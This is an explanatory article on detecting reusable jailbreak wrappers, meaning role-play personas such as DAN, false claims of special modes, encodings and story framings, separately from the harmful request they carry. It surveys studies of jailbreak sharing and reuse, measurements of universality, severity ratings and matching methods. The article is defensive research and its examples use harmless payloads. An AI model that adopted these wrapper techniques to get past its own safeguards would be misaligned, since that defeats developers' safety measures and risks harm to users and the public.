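# Detecting reusable jailbreak wrappers, encodings and role-play framings without relying on the harmful request

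## What is a jailbreak wrapper, and why detect it separately from the request?

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI chatbot so that it answers a request its developer meant it to refuse. Many jailbreaks combine a payload, which is the request itself, with a wrapper. The wrapper is text that surrounds the payload, or a change to its written form, meant to stop the chatbot's safeguards from working. A user can reuse a wrapper with a different payload, so one that works once may work for hundreds of requests. The usual defence is a filter that judges whether the payload is dangerous, but a defender could also look for the wrapper, regardless of the payload.

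### The layers of safeguards

A large language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, learns from an enormous amount of text, some of which contains dangerous knowledge. Developers therefore train the model to refuse certain requests. In one common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the model's answers and the developer adjusts the model towards the answers they rated well. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) write in *International AI Safety Report* that such training is weak because human ratings can be inconsistent or incomplete, and because nobody has specified the wanted behaviour precisely enough to cover every use.

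Refusal training is built into the model, and most production systems add separate guard models outside it. In the usual arrangement, described in *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026), one filter checks the user's prompt before it reaches the main model and another checks the response before it reaches the user. Each check requires an extra run of the guard model. These filters are classifiers, smaller AI systems that sort text into allowed and blocked. After the conversation, the company also analyses its records for patterns of misuse. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) lists all of these layers for Claude Fable 5, a model from June 2026, and a later Anthropic post adds access controls, which limit who can use a capability. This layering is called defence in depth. No layer is reliable alone, but one may catch a prompt that another misses.

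Jailbreaks differ from prompt injection, in which a third party hides instructions in material, such as a web page, that the model reads while working for someone else. Some researchers use "prompt injection" for both, including Bengio and colleagues, who report that attackers given ten tries got through the layers of safeguards about half the time on major models released between April 2024 and July 2025. The best systems have improved since then, but the gap between companies is wide. In July 2026 the research nonprofit FAR.AI ran the same automated attacks against four leading models and estimated what an attacker would have to spend to find a widely reusable jailbreak for each. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that $58 was enough to find one for Grok 4.5 that worked in every domain tested, while the attacks found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol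 at an estimated cost below $14,000. These estimates assume a low-effort attacker using FAR.AI's toolkit, so a skilled attacker might do better.

### Wrapper and payload

Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreaksOverTime*, a study of how jailbreaks changed over ten months, write a malicious prompt as

*x* = *e* || *p*

where *e* is the exploit (the wrapper), *p* is the payload, and the two bars mean that one string of text follows directly on the other. A harmless payload shows the structure just as well as a harmful one. Let *e* be a paragraph that tells the chatbot to play a character who has no rules, and that ends by inviting a first question. Let *p* be "How do I bake a white loaf?" Replace *p* with a question about mending a bicycle tyre and not a letter of *e* has to change. Piet and colleagues describe a popular jailbreak from 2023 whose text ended in a placeholder; users pasted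 their question over it and altered nothing else. A wrapper with a fixed text and one place for the payload is a slot wrapper.

A universal jailbreak is a wrapper that works for many different harmful payloads. Piet and colleagues distinguish these from single-purpose jailbreaks, which an attacker has to build anew for each payload, so they take more effort to use and are pointless to share. They believe that most jailbreaks in circulation so far are universal, but they say this to explain their choice of subject, not as a count.

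Organisations differ on how many payloads a wrapper must work with to count as "universal". FAR.AI requires success on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. Anthropic calls a jailbreak universal if it unblocks a whole class of harmful behaviours. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, instead grades scope in its draft rating system for cybersecurity jailbreaks. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, a jailbreak gets a scope score of 0 if it works for only one action and cannot be adapted, and a 3 if it works without redesign in at least two unrelated categories of cyberattack. A wrapper that succeeded on half the requests in every category could score a 3 and still fall short of FAR.AI's threshold. All three organisations treat breadth, which is a property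 of the wrapper, as part of what makes a jailbreak serious.

### Kinds of wrapper

MLCommons (2026), a consortium that develops AI benchmarks, sorts single-message jailbreaks by how they manipulate the model, and warns that each mechanism can take many surface forms. Other lists often group jailbreaks by the harm that results, which is of little use for recognising the wrapper. For detection, the three main groups are false instructions and role-play, encodings, and framings that reshape the request.

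With false instructions, an attacker tells the model that its rules have changed or that it is running in a special mode. With role-play, the attacker gives it a part to play that the rules would not bind. Kumari's *Business Standard* article *Explained* mentions fictional characters, researchers and cybersecurity experts. Both methods exploit a tension in chatbots, which developers build to follow instructions but also to refuse some of them. These wrappers are often slot wrappers, which fit *e* || *p* exactly.

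Encodings change how the payload is written. In Base64, a standard way of writing computer data as ordinary characters, "bread" becomes "YnJlYWQ=". A cipher that moves each letter thirteen places along the alphabet turns it into "oernq". The prompt then contains *c*(*p*), the payload *p* after some transformation *c*, often with a line of instructions *e* before it, written *e* || *c*(*p*). The wrapper and payload are still separable, since anyone who identifies *c* can reverse it to recover the original question. Odd spellings and translations work similarly but are harder to reverse exactly.

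A reshaping wrapper rewrites the payload into its own story or task. Someone who wants the bread recipe might ask for a scene in which a grandmother, her hands now too stiff to knead, talks her grandson through a loaf with all the quantities. No sentence in that prompt is the request. Cut out the story and the request goes with it. Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding in Plain Text*, therefore use a different notation,

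*X* = *S*(*G*, *F*)

in which *G* is the goal, *F* is the framing (the role, scene or stated purpose), and *S* is whatever process composes the two into one prompt. Joining strings would be a very simple *S*, and under it any goal could go with any framing. Farzam and colleagues point out that fluent prompts do not work this way, because not every goal makes sense in every framing. The grandmother can teach bread; she is a poor vehicle for a question about printer drivers. So *e* || *p* fails for these wrappers, and how far the parts can still come apart is a problem in its own right.

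The same paper models why a change of framing can change the answer. A task has rewards *r* and penalties *b* on several counts, and the framing sets weights *ω*(*F*) for how much each count matters. The chatbot complies when the weighted total *ω*(*F*) · (*r* − *b*) exceeds a threshold *U*. Suppose a request scores +3 on usefulness and −5 on risk, and *U* is zero. With equal weights of 1, the total is −2 and the chatbot refuses. A framing that halves the weight on risk raises the total to +0.5, and the chatbot complies, although the task is the same. Farzam and colleagues borrowed this scheme from research on human attitudes. It is a conceptual model, and nobody has measured such weights in a real network.

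### Four cases

A payload is harmful or harmless, and it comes with a wrapper or without one. A wrapper detector flags a prompt because of its wrapper. A request classifier flags a prompt, or the answer to it, because the content is harmful. If each did its own job perfectly, the results would be these:

| Prompt | Wrapper detector | Request classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless payload, no wrapper (a plain question about bread) | passes | passes |
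| Harmful payload, no wrapper (a dangerous request made openly) | passes | flags |
| Harmless payload in a wrapper (the bread question inside the role-play) | flags | passes |
| Harmful payload in a wrapper | flags | flags |

They disagree about the open dangerous request and the wrapped bread question. A wrapper detector isn't designed to catch the open request, so it cannot be the only safeguard, and refusal training or a request classifier has to deal with people who simply ask. The wrapped bread question is more awkward because the detector correctly flags the wrapper even though the request is harmless.

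In practice, a detector meant to judge the request may also react to the wrapper. *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models* (2026) plots a content-based detector's score as it processes a prompt word by word. For openly harmful requests, the score climbs within the first 10 to 20 tokens (words or pieces of words). For requests inside role-play and similar templates, it climbs later, once the harmful content arrives, as one would hope from a request classifier. However, the plots cover only six chosen prompts, and *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) reports a larger effect in the opposite direction. A detector trained on plain harmful requests flagged 78% of harmless but edgy prompts when they were placed inside a jailbreak template, so it was reacting to the wrapper instead of the request. Adding wrapped harmless prompts,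 labelled harmless, to its training data reduced that figure to zero, and the detector still caught every harmful prompt, wrapped or plain. The same remedy failed at one of two points in a model with a different architecture.

On a poorly designed test set, a high score can come from judging the payload or from recognising the wrapper, with no way to tell which. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) audits a test set for tools that protect AI systems connected to outside software. Two thirds of the set consisted of texts inside five fixed wrappers, four for the malicious examples and a neutral one for the benign. Each malicious wrapper contained its own telltale phrase, and no text appeared in both a malicious and a benign wrapper. A rule that checked only the opening characters of each text, and never the payload, beat an engine with 93 patterns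 on all three reported measures. To separate the two explanations, a test needs harmful and benign payloads, each with and without a wrapper, and preferably the same payloads in both forms.

### Detection rate and false positive rate

A detector's detection rate is the share of jailbreak prompts it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of harmless prompts it flags. Judging a detector takes both rates, since one that flagged everything would have a perfect detection rate. Most detectors give each prompt a score and flag those above a threshold, so lowering the threshold raises both rates. Piet and colleagues' best detector reached a detection rate of 99.7% at a false positive rate of 0.1%, meaning it missed three in every thousand jailbreak prompts and flagged one in every thousand harmless ones.

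Companies choose how to balance this trade-off. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, and calls this buffer the safety margin. It made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. After researchers at Amazon reported a way around the safeguards in June 2026, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The new classifier also blocks more harmless coding and debugging work than before.

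A wrapper detector's false positive rate also depends on which harmless prompts are in the test. Piet and colleagues took theirs from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, so their 0.1% is the rate for everyday traffic. The same detector might have a very different rate on a test made up entirely of wrapped bread questions. By the definition above, every question it flagged would count as a false positive, even though each contained a real wrapper.

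### Reasons to look for the wrapper alone

The simplest reason to detect a wrapper separately is to avoid having to detect each payload individually. If one wrapper carries hundreds of payloads, recognising the wrapper deals with all of them, including ones nobody has thought of yet.

A request classifier needs a description of each kind of harm. Anthropic's cybersecurity classifiers sort requests into four categories: prohibited uses such as ransomware, high-risk work such as writing exploits, lower-risk work such as scanning public systems, and benign tasks such as debugging. Anthropic gives long lists of examples for each and expects to revise them. Fraud that involves no malware falls outside these classifiers. A role-play wrapper reads the same whether the question inside it concerns malware or fraud, so a detector that recognises the wrapper needs no new list when a new kind of harm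 appears, although it does need updating as wrappers change.

Another reason to detect wrappers separately is that an encoding can hide the request from a filter. A capable model may be able to decode a ciphered request that a smaller filter cannot, which leaves the filter no content to classify. The filter may still be able to detect that the text is in cipher. A filter on the model's output can also catch a harmful answer, but only if it can read the answer.

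Speed is another reason to use a separate detector, though it also applies to request classifiers. A small classifier can be ready within days, while retraining a leading model is slow and expensive. Piet and colleagues note that a leading model's safety training often lags months behind the latest jailbreaks.

Detecting wrappers separately has two possible problems. The detector may block novelists, game players, programmers and teachers who use role-play, invented scenes and encoded text for innocent purposes. And when the request has been rewritten as part of the wrapper's story, there may be no separate wrapper to detect.

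## How do wrappers spread among users, and how reusable are they?

### The early record

Soon after ChatGPT came out in November 2022, users began posting jailbreaks for others to copy. In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 15,140 prompts shared between December 2022 and December 2023 from three Reddit forums, six Discord servers, three prompt-sharing websites and two existing datasets. They counted 1,405 of these as jailbreaks, relying mostly on how users had presented them. A prompt qualified if its poster had tagged it as a jailbreak or if it appeared in a place devoted to jailbreaking.

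Most of the people who shared jailbreaks were amateurs, and 632 of the 803 accounts posted only once. Another 28 accounts posted for more than 100 days and shared an average of nine jailbreaks each. The most active account refined and shared 36 jailbreaks across three Discord servers over 250 days, and adapted its GPT-3.5 prompts for GPT-4 and Google's Bard.

To identify variants of the same prompt, Shen and colleagues compared every pair of prompts by Levenshtein distance, the number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into another. They linked two prompts whenever a similarity score based on this distance exceeded 0.5, then ran a clustering algorithm on the resulting network. This produced 131 clusters, which they call communities. Because the method compares spelling, wrappers that use the same trick in different words can end up in different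 communities, so the number of distinct tricks is probably well below 131.

About nine in ten communities contained fewer than nine prompts. On average, these small communities appeared in two places, came from two accounts and lasted 42 days, while the larger ones averaged seven places, 24 accounts and 208 days. Shen and colleagues suggest that effectiveness explains the difference, because users share and edit wrappers that work, while those that fail to spread disappear quickly. That is plausible, but size alone explains part of the gap, since a community with more prompts will usually have more authors and a longer span between its first and last post.

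The earliest large community grew around DAN ("Do Anything Now"), a character supposedly free of the developer's rules. Its first prompt appeared on a Reddit forum on 8 January 2023. Variants reached other forums and Discord about a month later, and new ones kept appearing until October. Another large community added false claims about a special operating mode to the role-play. Its prompts averaged 934 tokens, compared with 426 in the DAN community. Jailbreaks in general grew longer during the year, and their length peaked in each of the three months when OpenAI released more capable versions of ChatGPT with stronger security. Users seem to have responded to better safeguards by both extending old wrappers and inventing new ones.

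New wrappers usually appeared first on Reddit or Discord and reached the websites an average of 23 days later. One community took 142 days to get from Discord to Reddit. Shen and colleagues found comments in which Discord users asked each other not to post the prompts publicly, for fear of detection. From September 2023, the websites supplied more than three quarters of the jailbreaks each month. Some website users packaged a wrapper with a model and released the pair as a kind of service.

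### Testing one wrapper on many payloads

Shen and colleagues tested whether popular wrappers work for many payloads. They took five prompts from each of the 11 largest communities, 55 in all, and combined each with 390 questions that OpenAI's usage policy prohibited at the time. The questions covered 13 subjects, from malware to legal advice, and the researchers submitted each combination to GPT-3.5 five times. Without a wrapper, the model answered 41% of the questions, mostly in milder subjects such as political lobbying. With a wrapper, the average rose to 68.5%. The best wrapper reached 99.8%, and 15 of the 55 exceeded 95%.

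Many of these wrappers also worked on models they were not written for. The most effective ones succeeded more than 90% of the time on Google's PaLM 2 and on three open models. In 2023, a user could therefore copy one wrapper from a forum and use it for almost any question on several companies' models.

A few wrappers made the model refuse requests it would otherwise have answered. GPT-3.5 readily drafted political campaign emails when asked directly, but refused inside a wrapper from one community because the character it was playing had a single, unrelated purpose. A slot wrapper can therefore work better with some payloads than others, even though any text can be inserted into it.

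Wrappers can also become less reusable when a model is updated. After OpenAI updated ChatGPT on 6 November 2023, about 71% of the tested prompts succeeded less than 10% of the time. Rewording part of a blocked prompt restored much of its effect, which suggests that the new safeguard relied heavily on the wording of known prompts.

### How much of the shared material is reusable?

Shen and colleagues had three people check a sample of 400 prompts, and they agreed almost perfectly on which were jailbreaks. But not every jailbreak prompt can be reused with an arbitrary payload. Piet and colleagues needed wrappers that could be for *JailbreaksOverTime*, so they went back through JailbreakHub, the collection behind the earlier study. They started with 3,219 entries labelled as jailbreaks (more than the 1,405 that Shen and colleagues analysed), removed duplicates and sorted the remaining 2,674.

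Only 938 of these (35%) were universal jailbreaks, and 866 of those came without a payload. People who share a reusable wrapper therefore nearly always share it empty, for others to fill in. This is good evidence that the split between wrapper and payload, *e* || *p*, reflects how users treat these prompts.

Of the other 1,736 entries, a keyword filter removed 1,036, all from the website FlowGPT. These were typically long role-play stories meant to draw explicit content out of poorly safeguarded models, and users could not swap in an arbitrary question. The rest included other single-purpose jailbreaks, harmful requests with no wrapper, harmless or borderline prompts, and instructions for using a prompt.

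These figures seem to conflict with Piet and colleagues' belief that most jailbreaks in circulation are universal. Both could be true, because the count covers posts rather than uses. One person may use a custom story a few times, while thousands paste their questions into a popular universal wrapper. The 35% is also rough. The researchers removed duplicates by source and time, so the same text posted on two sites could count twice, and the keyword filter may have discarded some reusable wrappers along with the stories. Still, roughly two thirds of the texts people had labelled jailbreaks in this collection were not reusable wrappers, and there is no particular reason to expect a detector built only for reusable wrappers to catch them.

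### A simulated record of daily use

To study change over time, Piet and colleagues needed to know which wrappers people used on each day of 2023. Chatbot companies keep that information private, so the researchers simulated it from the votes on JailbreakChat, a website where visitors uploaded wrappers and voted on whether they worked. The Internet Archive had saved 188 snapshots of the site between February and December 2023. The researchers took 76 wrappers from these snapshots, each a single message with a marked place for the payload, and estimated each wrapper's net votes (upvotes minus downvotes) for every day.

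They then imagined two kinds of user. Novices pick a wrapper because it is well known, and experienced users pick one that is gaining attention. If *vᵢ* is the net vote count of wrapper *i*, its weight *φᵢ* is

*φᵢ* = *vᵢ* for novices, and *φᵢ* = d*vᵢ*/d*t* for experienced users,

where d*vᵢ*/d*t* is the rate at which its votes are growing and any negative weight becomes zero. A user picks wrapper *i* with probability *φᵢ* divided by the sum of all the weights. Suppose the site lists only two wrappers, an old one with 900 votes that gains one a day and a new one with 100 votes that gains nine a day. A novice picks the old one 90% of the time and an experienced user picks the new one 90% of the time. Since the simulation treats both kinds of user as equally common, each wrapper ends up with half of the day's use.

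The researchers drew ten prompts per day, 3,000 in all, and added others from JailbreakHub to reach about 3,900. They put a different harmful question in each wrapper that lacked a payload, so that a detector could not succeed by memorising the questions. For comparison, they added 19,650 harmless prompts from the same months, taken from WildChat, a collection of real conversations.

The dataset therefore contains a lot of reuse by design. Seventy-six wrappers account for 3,000 prompts, or about 39 appearances each, but nobody observed those appearances. The votes came from people who logged in to one website. The equal split between novices and experienced users and the constant rate of ten jailbreaks a day are both assumptions.

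WildChat gives some evidence of real behaviour. While cleaning it, Piet and colleagues ran each prompt through a model, examined about 1,200 prompts whose answers a content filter had flagged, and found 54 jailbreaks. That is under 0.3% of the conversations they used, though they would have missed jailbreaks that failed on their model. The finished dataset is suited to studying how wrappers change, but it greatly overstates how often people use them, because jailbreaks make up about 17% of it.

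### Drift

Piet and colleagues trained a detector on the first month of this data and did not update it afterward. The share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% at first to 5.5% nine months later, because the wrappers people used had drifted away from those it was trained on.

The 5.5% rate is more than 25 times the original, and users who find a wrapper that gets through are likely to share it. Still, a detector that nobody had updated for most of a year caught more than nine in ten jailbreaks, during a period when ChatGPT's safeguards changed several times. The detector's confidence declined gradually, which fits Shen and colleagues' data, where users lengthened and edited the same few families of text for months. This gradual decline is also why Piet and colleagues could keep a second detector current by retraining it every week.

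The measured speed of drift also depends partly on how well votes track use, because the simulation adds each JailbreakChat wrapper on the day it received the most net votes, as if nobody had used it earlier. The study covers only single-message jailbreaks that people wrote by hand and that work for any payload. Piet and colleagues acknowledge that single-purpose jailbreaks and those that build up over several messages may drift at a different pace.

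### Sharing since 2023

JailbreakChat is no longer maintained, and the evidence on sharing is less complete for 2025 and 2026 than for 2023. Public material is still easy to find. FAR.AI writes in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* that someone could find the components of some working jailbreaks in about fifteen minutes of ordinary searching.

Other wrappers circulate in closed groups and criminal services, where outsiders cannot count them. The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, published with a podcast interview of FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members across its cells to jailbreak chatbots. Shen and colleagues noted in 2023 that jailbreak prompts were turning up in underground services built on public models. Neither source measures how many wrappers people sell or pass on this way.

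Well-meaning researchers also keep wrappers private, sometimes against their wishes. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that people who find jailbreaks face different reporting channels at each company and confidentiality agreements that stop them from publishing. Both report jailbreaks to companies, so they have a stake in the issue. If they are right, one company may know of a wrapper for some time while its competitors do not, which hinders any defence that relies on shared signatures (stored descriptions of known wrappers).

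### Measuring reusability in 2026

The most detailed recent test of reusability is the one behind FAR.AI's leaderboard. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) breaks jailbreaks down into 67 components, called primitives. Twenty-three carry the payload, for instance by presenting it as the missing part of a fictional document. Another 21 add context or pressure, such as a persona or a false claim of authority. Seventeen change the payload's form, through encodings or by turning text into an image, and six are fixed follow-up messages. A complete attack combines one payload component with any number of context or pressure components, at most one change of form and possibly a follow-up, which allows more than 100 million combinations.

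Most of the components come from published papers, code repositories and online communities, but FAR.AI generally rewrote them in a generic form. The team expected exact copies of public prompts to do worse because companies block widely circulated texts, so it treated public sources as "a supply of mechanisms, not of ready-made attacks". In 2023 a user could paste a text from a forum and expect it to work, but FAR.AI's approach assumes that by 2026 people mainly reuse the technique and write new wording for it.

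The team tested 1,000 random combinations and 500 that an experienced attacker had chosen. Each combination went through up to three rounds, scored separately for each model in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyberattacks. The first round used eight harmful requests, and a combination had to succeed on at least four to advance. The second used 24 new requests and again required success on at least half. The third used all 72 requests in the domain, and a combination had to succeed on at least 54 to meet FAR.AI's three-quarters threshold. An automated judge counted an answer as a success only if it complied, stayed on the subject and contained enough of the harmful content.

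FAR.AI adds up the two searches in its press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026):

| Model (July 2026) | Universal among 1,000 random combinations | Universal among 500 expert combinations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | 448 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | 249 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The 448 jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 all recombine the same 67 components, and the expert relied heavily on a handful that had worked before. More than three quarters of the expert's combinations were universal on Grok 4.5, compared with about one in sixteen of the random ones. The expert's combinations were also more likely to work in three or more domains, while most of the random successes were confined to one. The totals are more likely to be too low than too high, because when Timm and colleagues compared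 the automated judge with human labels, it had missed about 24% of real successes and wrongly counted about 2% of failures as successes.

The same 1,500 combinations produced hundreds of universal jailbreaks on two models and none on the other two, so universality depends on the model as much as on the wrapper. It can also change between versions of one model. Ten of the expert's combinations were universal for biological requests on Grok 4.3, but none were on Grok 4.5, although the other four domains had about as many universal combinations as before or more.

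The zeros do not cover attacks that adapt to the target's responses. Timm and colleagues left these out because they cost far more to run, but note that they can be particularly effective against the best-defended models. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025) of the UK AI Security Institute reports that his team had broken every leading model it tested, although the time needed for some models had risen from ten minutes to seven hours within six months. Davies also defines a universal jailbreak differently, as one that supports a harmful project through many exchanges with the model and yields accurate information throughout. FAR.AI checks whether answers are relevant and specific but does not directly test their accuracy.

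Newer models have since overtaken all four in the table. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, run by the AI testing company Gray Swan, gives the chance that a single jailbreak attempt succeeds. For requests about chemical weapons, it was 5.7% on Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% on OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, both from November 2026. These rates can't be compared with FAR.AI's totals because they don't show whether anyone has found a universal jailbreak. A 5.7% success rate could come from one universal jailbreak that works nearly every time and many wrappers that never do, or from many wrappers that each work occasionally.

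### Breadth in severity ratings

Companies that receive jailbreak reports have to decide which to fix first, and recent rating systems count reusability as one part of severity. Anthropic's July 2026 draft for cybersecurity jailbreaks scores them on four axes. Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, and breadth is how many targets, tasks or types of attack the same technique works on. Ease of weaponization is how little effort it takes to turn the technique into a working attack, and discoverability is how easily an attacker could obtain it. The scores add up to a level from 0 to 4, which assessors may raise but not lower. If capability gain is zero, the scoring stops there, so a wrapper that works for everything but gives attackers nothing beyond existing tools is still rated informational.

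As Tom's Hardware points out, the Frontier Model Forum's November 2026 draft is very similar. Anthropic is a founding member of the Forum. The draft also has four components, each scored from 0 to 3, and capability gain limits how much the other three can change the result. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the system before then.

Anthropic's draft gives a technique a breadth score of 0 if it works on only one software vulnerability. The scope score in the Forum's draft also depends on whether an attacker could adapt the jailbreak to other tasks, so it gives some credit for potential reuse. Neither score's description includes a minimum success rate like FAR.AI's.

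0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, the scoring system of a bug-bounty programme for AI models, goes furthest in rewarding reuse. Its formula is

score = 10 × (0.25 *BV* + 0.15 *BM* + 0.3 *RT* + 0.3 *FD*),

where *BV* is the share of companies whose models the jailbreak affects, *BM* is the share of models, *RT* is the share of subjects to which the tactic can be adapted and *FD* is the quality of the answers. A jailbreak that affects three of five companies and seven of ten models, adapts to two of three subjects and produces answers of 80% quality scores 6.95 out of 10. Seventy per cent of the weight rests on how widely the tactic transfers, across companies, models or subjects.

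If a tactic works on every subject but the attacker has to rewrite the text each time, 0DIN would give it the highest score for retargeting. The Forum would score its scope above the lowest level but below the highest, because it needs redesign. FAR.AI tests a fixed combination on 72 requests, so it would probably not consider the tactic universal. A defender who compares new prompts with stored copies of known wrappers is in a similar position to FAR.AI, because the comparison works best when the attacker leaves the text unchanged.

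Both drafts also score spread separately from breadth, but they treat secrecy differently. Anthropic's draft gives a public technique the full score for discoverability and can give 0 to one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential. The Forum's draft gives its lowest score for ease of discovery to jailbreaks that take heavy spending, privileged access or specialised infrastructure to find. The Discord users who asked each other to keep their wrappers off public forums would have made them harder for outsiders to obtain, but no harder to discover independently.

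## Can known wrappers be found by matching?

The simplest wrapper detector stores signatures of known wrappers and compares each new prompt with them. A strict comparison rarely flags harmless prompts, but a small edit to the wrapper can evade it. A looser comparison catches more edited wrappers but also flags more harmless prompts.

### Exact text and regular expressions

A computer can check whether two texts are identical by comparing their hashes, which are short codes calculated from each text. Changing a single character produces a completely different hash. *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026), a test collection of malicious add-ons for AI agents, contains 131 groups of exact copies, totalling 983 records. The benchmark also hashes each text after removing stray spaces and surplus blank lines, so that copies that differ only in spacing still match.

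Hashing the whole prompt does little against slot wrappers, because every new payload changes the hash. The detector has to search the prompt for the wrapper's own text instead. It can use a regular expression, a pattern that allows limited variation. For example, "colou?r" matches both "color" and "colour". A defender could write a regular expression that matches a distinctive sentence from a role-play wrapper with any character name.

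How well matching works depends heavily on the phrase chosen. In *Efficient Jailbreak Mitigation Using Semantic Linear Classification in a Multi-Staged Pipeline* (2025), Rao, Singh and colleagues tried a scanner that scored prompts on structural signs and on words such as "ignore" and "secret". They abandoned it because it flagged harmless prompts that contained common keywords and missed newer, reworded attacks. A long phrase copied from a wrapper causes fewer false alarms than a common word, but it stops working once someone rewrites the sentence.

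### Near-duplicate text

A near-duplicate comparison breaks each text into short overlapping sequences and counts how many the two texts have in common. "How do I bake bread" contains three sequences of three words: "how do I", "do I bake" and "I bake bread". The usual score is the Jaccard similarity,

*J*(*A*, *B*) = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|,

where *A* and *B* are the two sets of sequences. The top of the fraction counts the sequences that appear in both texts, and the bottom counts those that appear in either. *Wiki Dumps to Training Corpora* (2026) describes using this measure to find Wikipedia articles built on a shared template, which is much like looking for a slot wrapper.

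Suppose two users paste the same 300-word wrapper and end it with different 15-word questions, one about bread and one about a bicycle tyre. Each 315-word prompt contains 313 three-word sequences. Both prompts contain the 298 sequences that lie wholly inside the wrapper. Each also has 15 of its own, 13 inside the question and two that straddle the join. The prompts therefore share 298 of 328 distinct sequences, which gives a similarity of 298/328, or 0.91.

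The table shows what happens if one user has edited the wrapper or if both questions are longer, assuming that no sequence repeats by chance.

| Difference between the two prompts | Shared sequences | Distinct sequences | Jaccard similarity | Share of the original wrapper's sequences that both prompts contain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different 15-word payloads only | 298 | 328 | 0.91 | 100% |
| Also, every tenth word of the wrapper differs | 210 | 416 | 0.50 | 70% |
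| Also, every third word of the wrapper differs | 0 | 626 | 0 | 0% |
| Same wrapper, different 150-word payloads | 298 | 598 | 0.50 | 100% |

Changing one word breaks all three sequences that contain it. If every tenth word differs, about 30% of the wrapper's sequences are lost, and the similarity score falls further because the new sequences in the edited text increase the denominator. If every third word differs, no three-word sequence survives, so the two wrappers score the same as unrelated texts, although a person would see at once that they were related.

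Thresholds from other uses of this method can therefore be too strict for jailbreaks. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes removing repeated material from an AI model's training data, gives a threshold of 0.95 for ordinary comparisons and 0.80 when one of the texts belongs to a test set. The Beam developers compared sequences of seven characters instead of three words, which would give the pair with the unedited wrapper a score of about 0.91. At 0.95, a detector would miss that pair because of a 15-word question. At 0.80, it would match that pair but miss the one in which every tenth word differs.

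A threshold a little below 0.5 would match both. Unrelated texts seldom share many three-word sequences, so this might cause few false alarms in everyday traffic. Harmless prompts with similar stock phrases, such as the opening of a role-playing game, are more likely to cause them. No threshold would match the pair that scored zero. Using two-word sequences would preserve about a third of that wrapper's sequences, but shorter sequences also match by chance more often.

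In the last row of the table, the wrapper is unchanged, but the longer payloads reduce the similarity to 0.50, the same score as for the edited wrapper with short payloads. A defender who has a copy of the wrapper without a payload can avoid this problem by measuring what share of the wrapper's sequences appear in the new prompt, as in the last column, because that share stays at 100% however long the payload is. Such copies should be easy to collect from public sites, where people nearly always share universal jailbreaks without a payload.

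Comparing every prompt with every stored wrapper, or with every other prompt, takes too long at scale. MinHash shortens the work by putting each set of sequences into several hundred random orders and recording which sequence comes first in each. The chance that two sets have the same first sequence in any one order equals their Jaccard similarity. With 200 random orders, the bread and tyre prompts would have the same first sequence in about 182. Locality-sensitive hashing then groups similar records so that the computer checks only likely matches. *Beam Model Technical Report* notes that this grouping can miss some pairs that meet the threshold.

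### Similarity of meaning

Users do reword wrappers. Shen and colleagues found that rewording restored much of the effect of prompts that OpenAI had blocked in 2023, and FAR.AI rewrites public jailbreaks before testing them. To match text with few words in common, defenders use embeddings. An embedding model turns a text into a long list of numbers, or vector, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The usual comparison is cosine similarity,

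cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (‖*a*‖ ‖*b*‖),

which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. For the short vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3), it is 24/25, or 0.96. Two versions of a role-play wrapper with no three-word sequence in common could still have a high cosine similarity.

Unlike a Jaccard score, a cosine similarity score means different things with different embedding models, so a defender has to choose the threshold by testing. An embedding of the whole prompt also mixes the wrapper with the payload. A long wrapper around a short question will usually dominate the embedding, but a two-sentence wrapper around a long document may hardly affect it. A drama teacher's harmless role-play exercise might also resemble a stored wrapper in meaning while sharing almost none of its wording.

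Rao and colleagues included this kind of matching in a larger defence. Their pipeline stores known attacks as vectors and blocks a new prompt if its nearest stored attack is close enough. It can also report the matching attack, which helps someone check the decision. Other stages include regular expressions, hand-written pattern rules, two trained classifiers for toxic text and jailbreaks, and a linear classifier that weighs the words and phrases in a prompt. The researchers collected 30,937 prompts, used more than 28,000 for training and the store of attacks, and kept the rest for testing.

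The stored attacks and the pair of classifiers together blocked 737 of 1,456 test attacks (50.6%). From this, Rao and colleagues argue that similarity matching alone is not enough for new or reworded attacks. But the classifiers also blocked 50.6% without the stored attacks. If both tests used the same attacks, as the description of the experiment implies, matching against stored attacks blocked nothing that the classifiers would have missed. An overly strict similarity threshold could explain this, so the result does not rule out matching in general.

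Adding the linear classifier to these two stages raised the share to 96.5%, the same as the classifier achieved alone. However, the classifier blocked about 13% of harmless prompts. The paper calls this false alarm rate low, but it counts "benign" as the positive class, and its discussion seems to mix up the two kinds of error.

Hand-written rules did better than the stored vectors. Together, the stored attacks, the two classifiers, a set of pattern rules and the guard model ShieldGemma blocked 65.7% of the attacks. ShieldGemma alone blocked less than 5%, so the rules probably account for at least ten percentage points of that.

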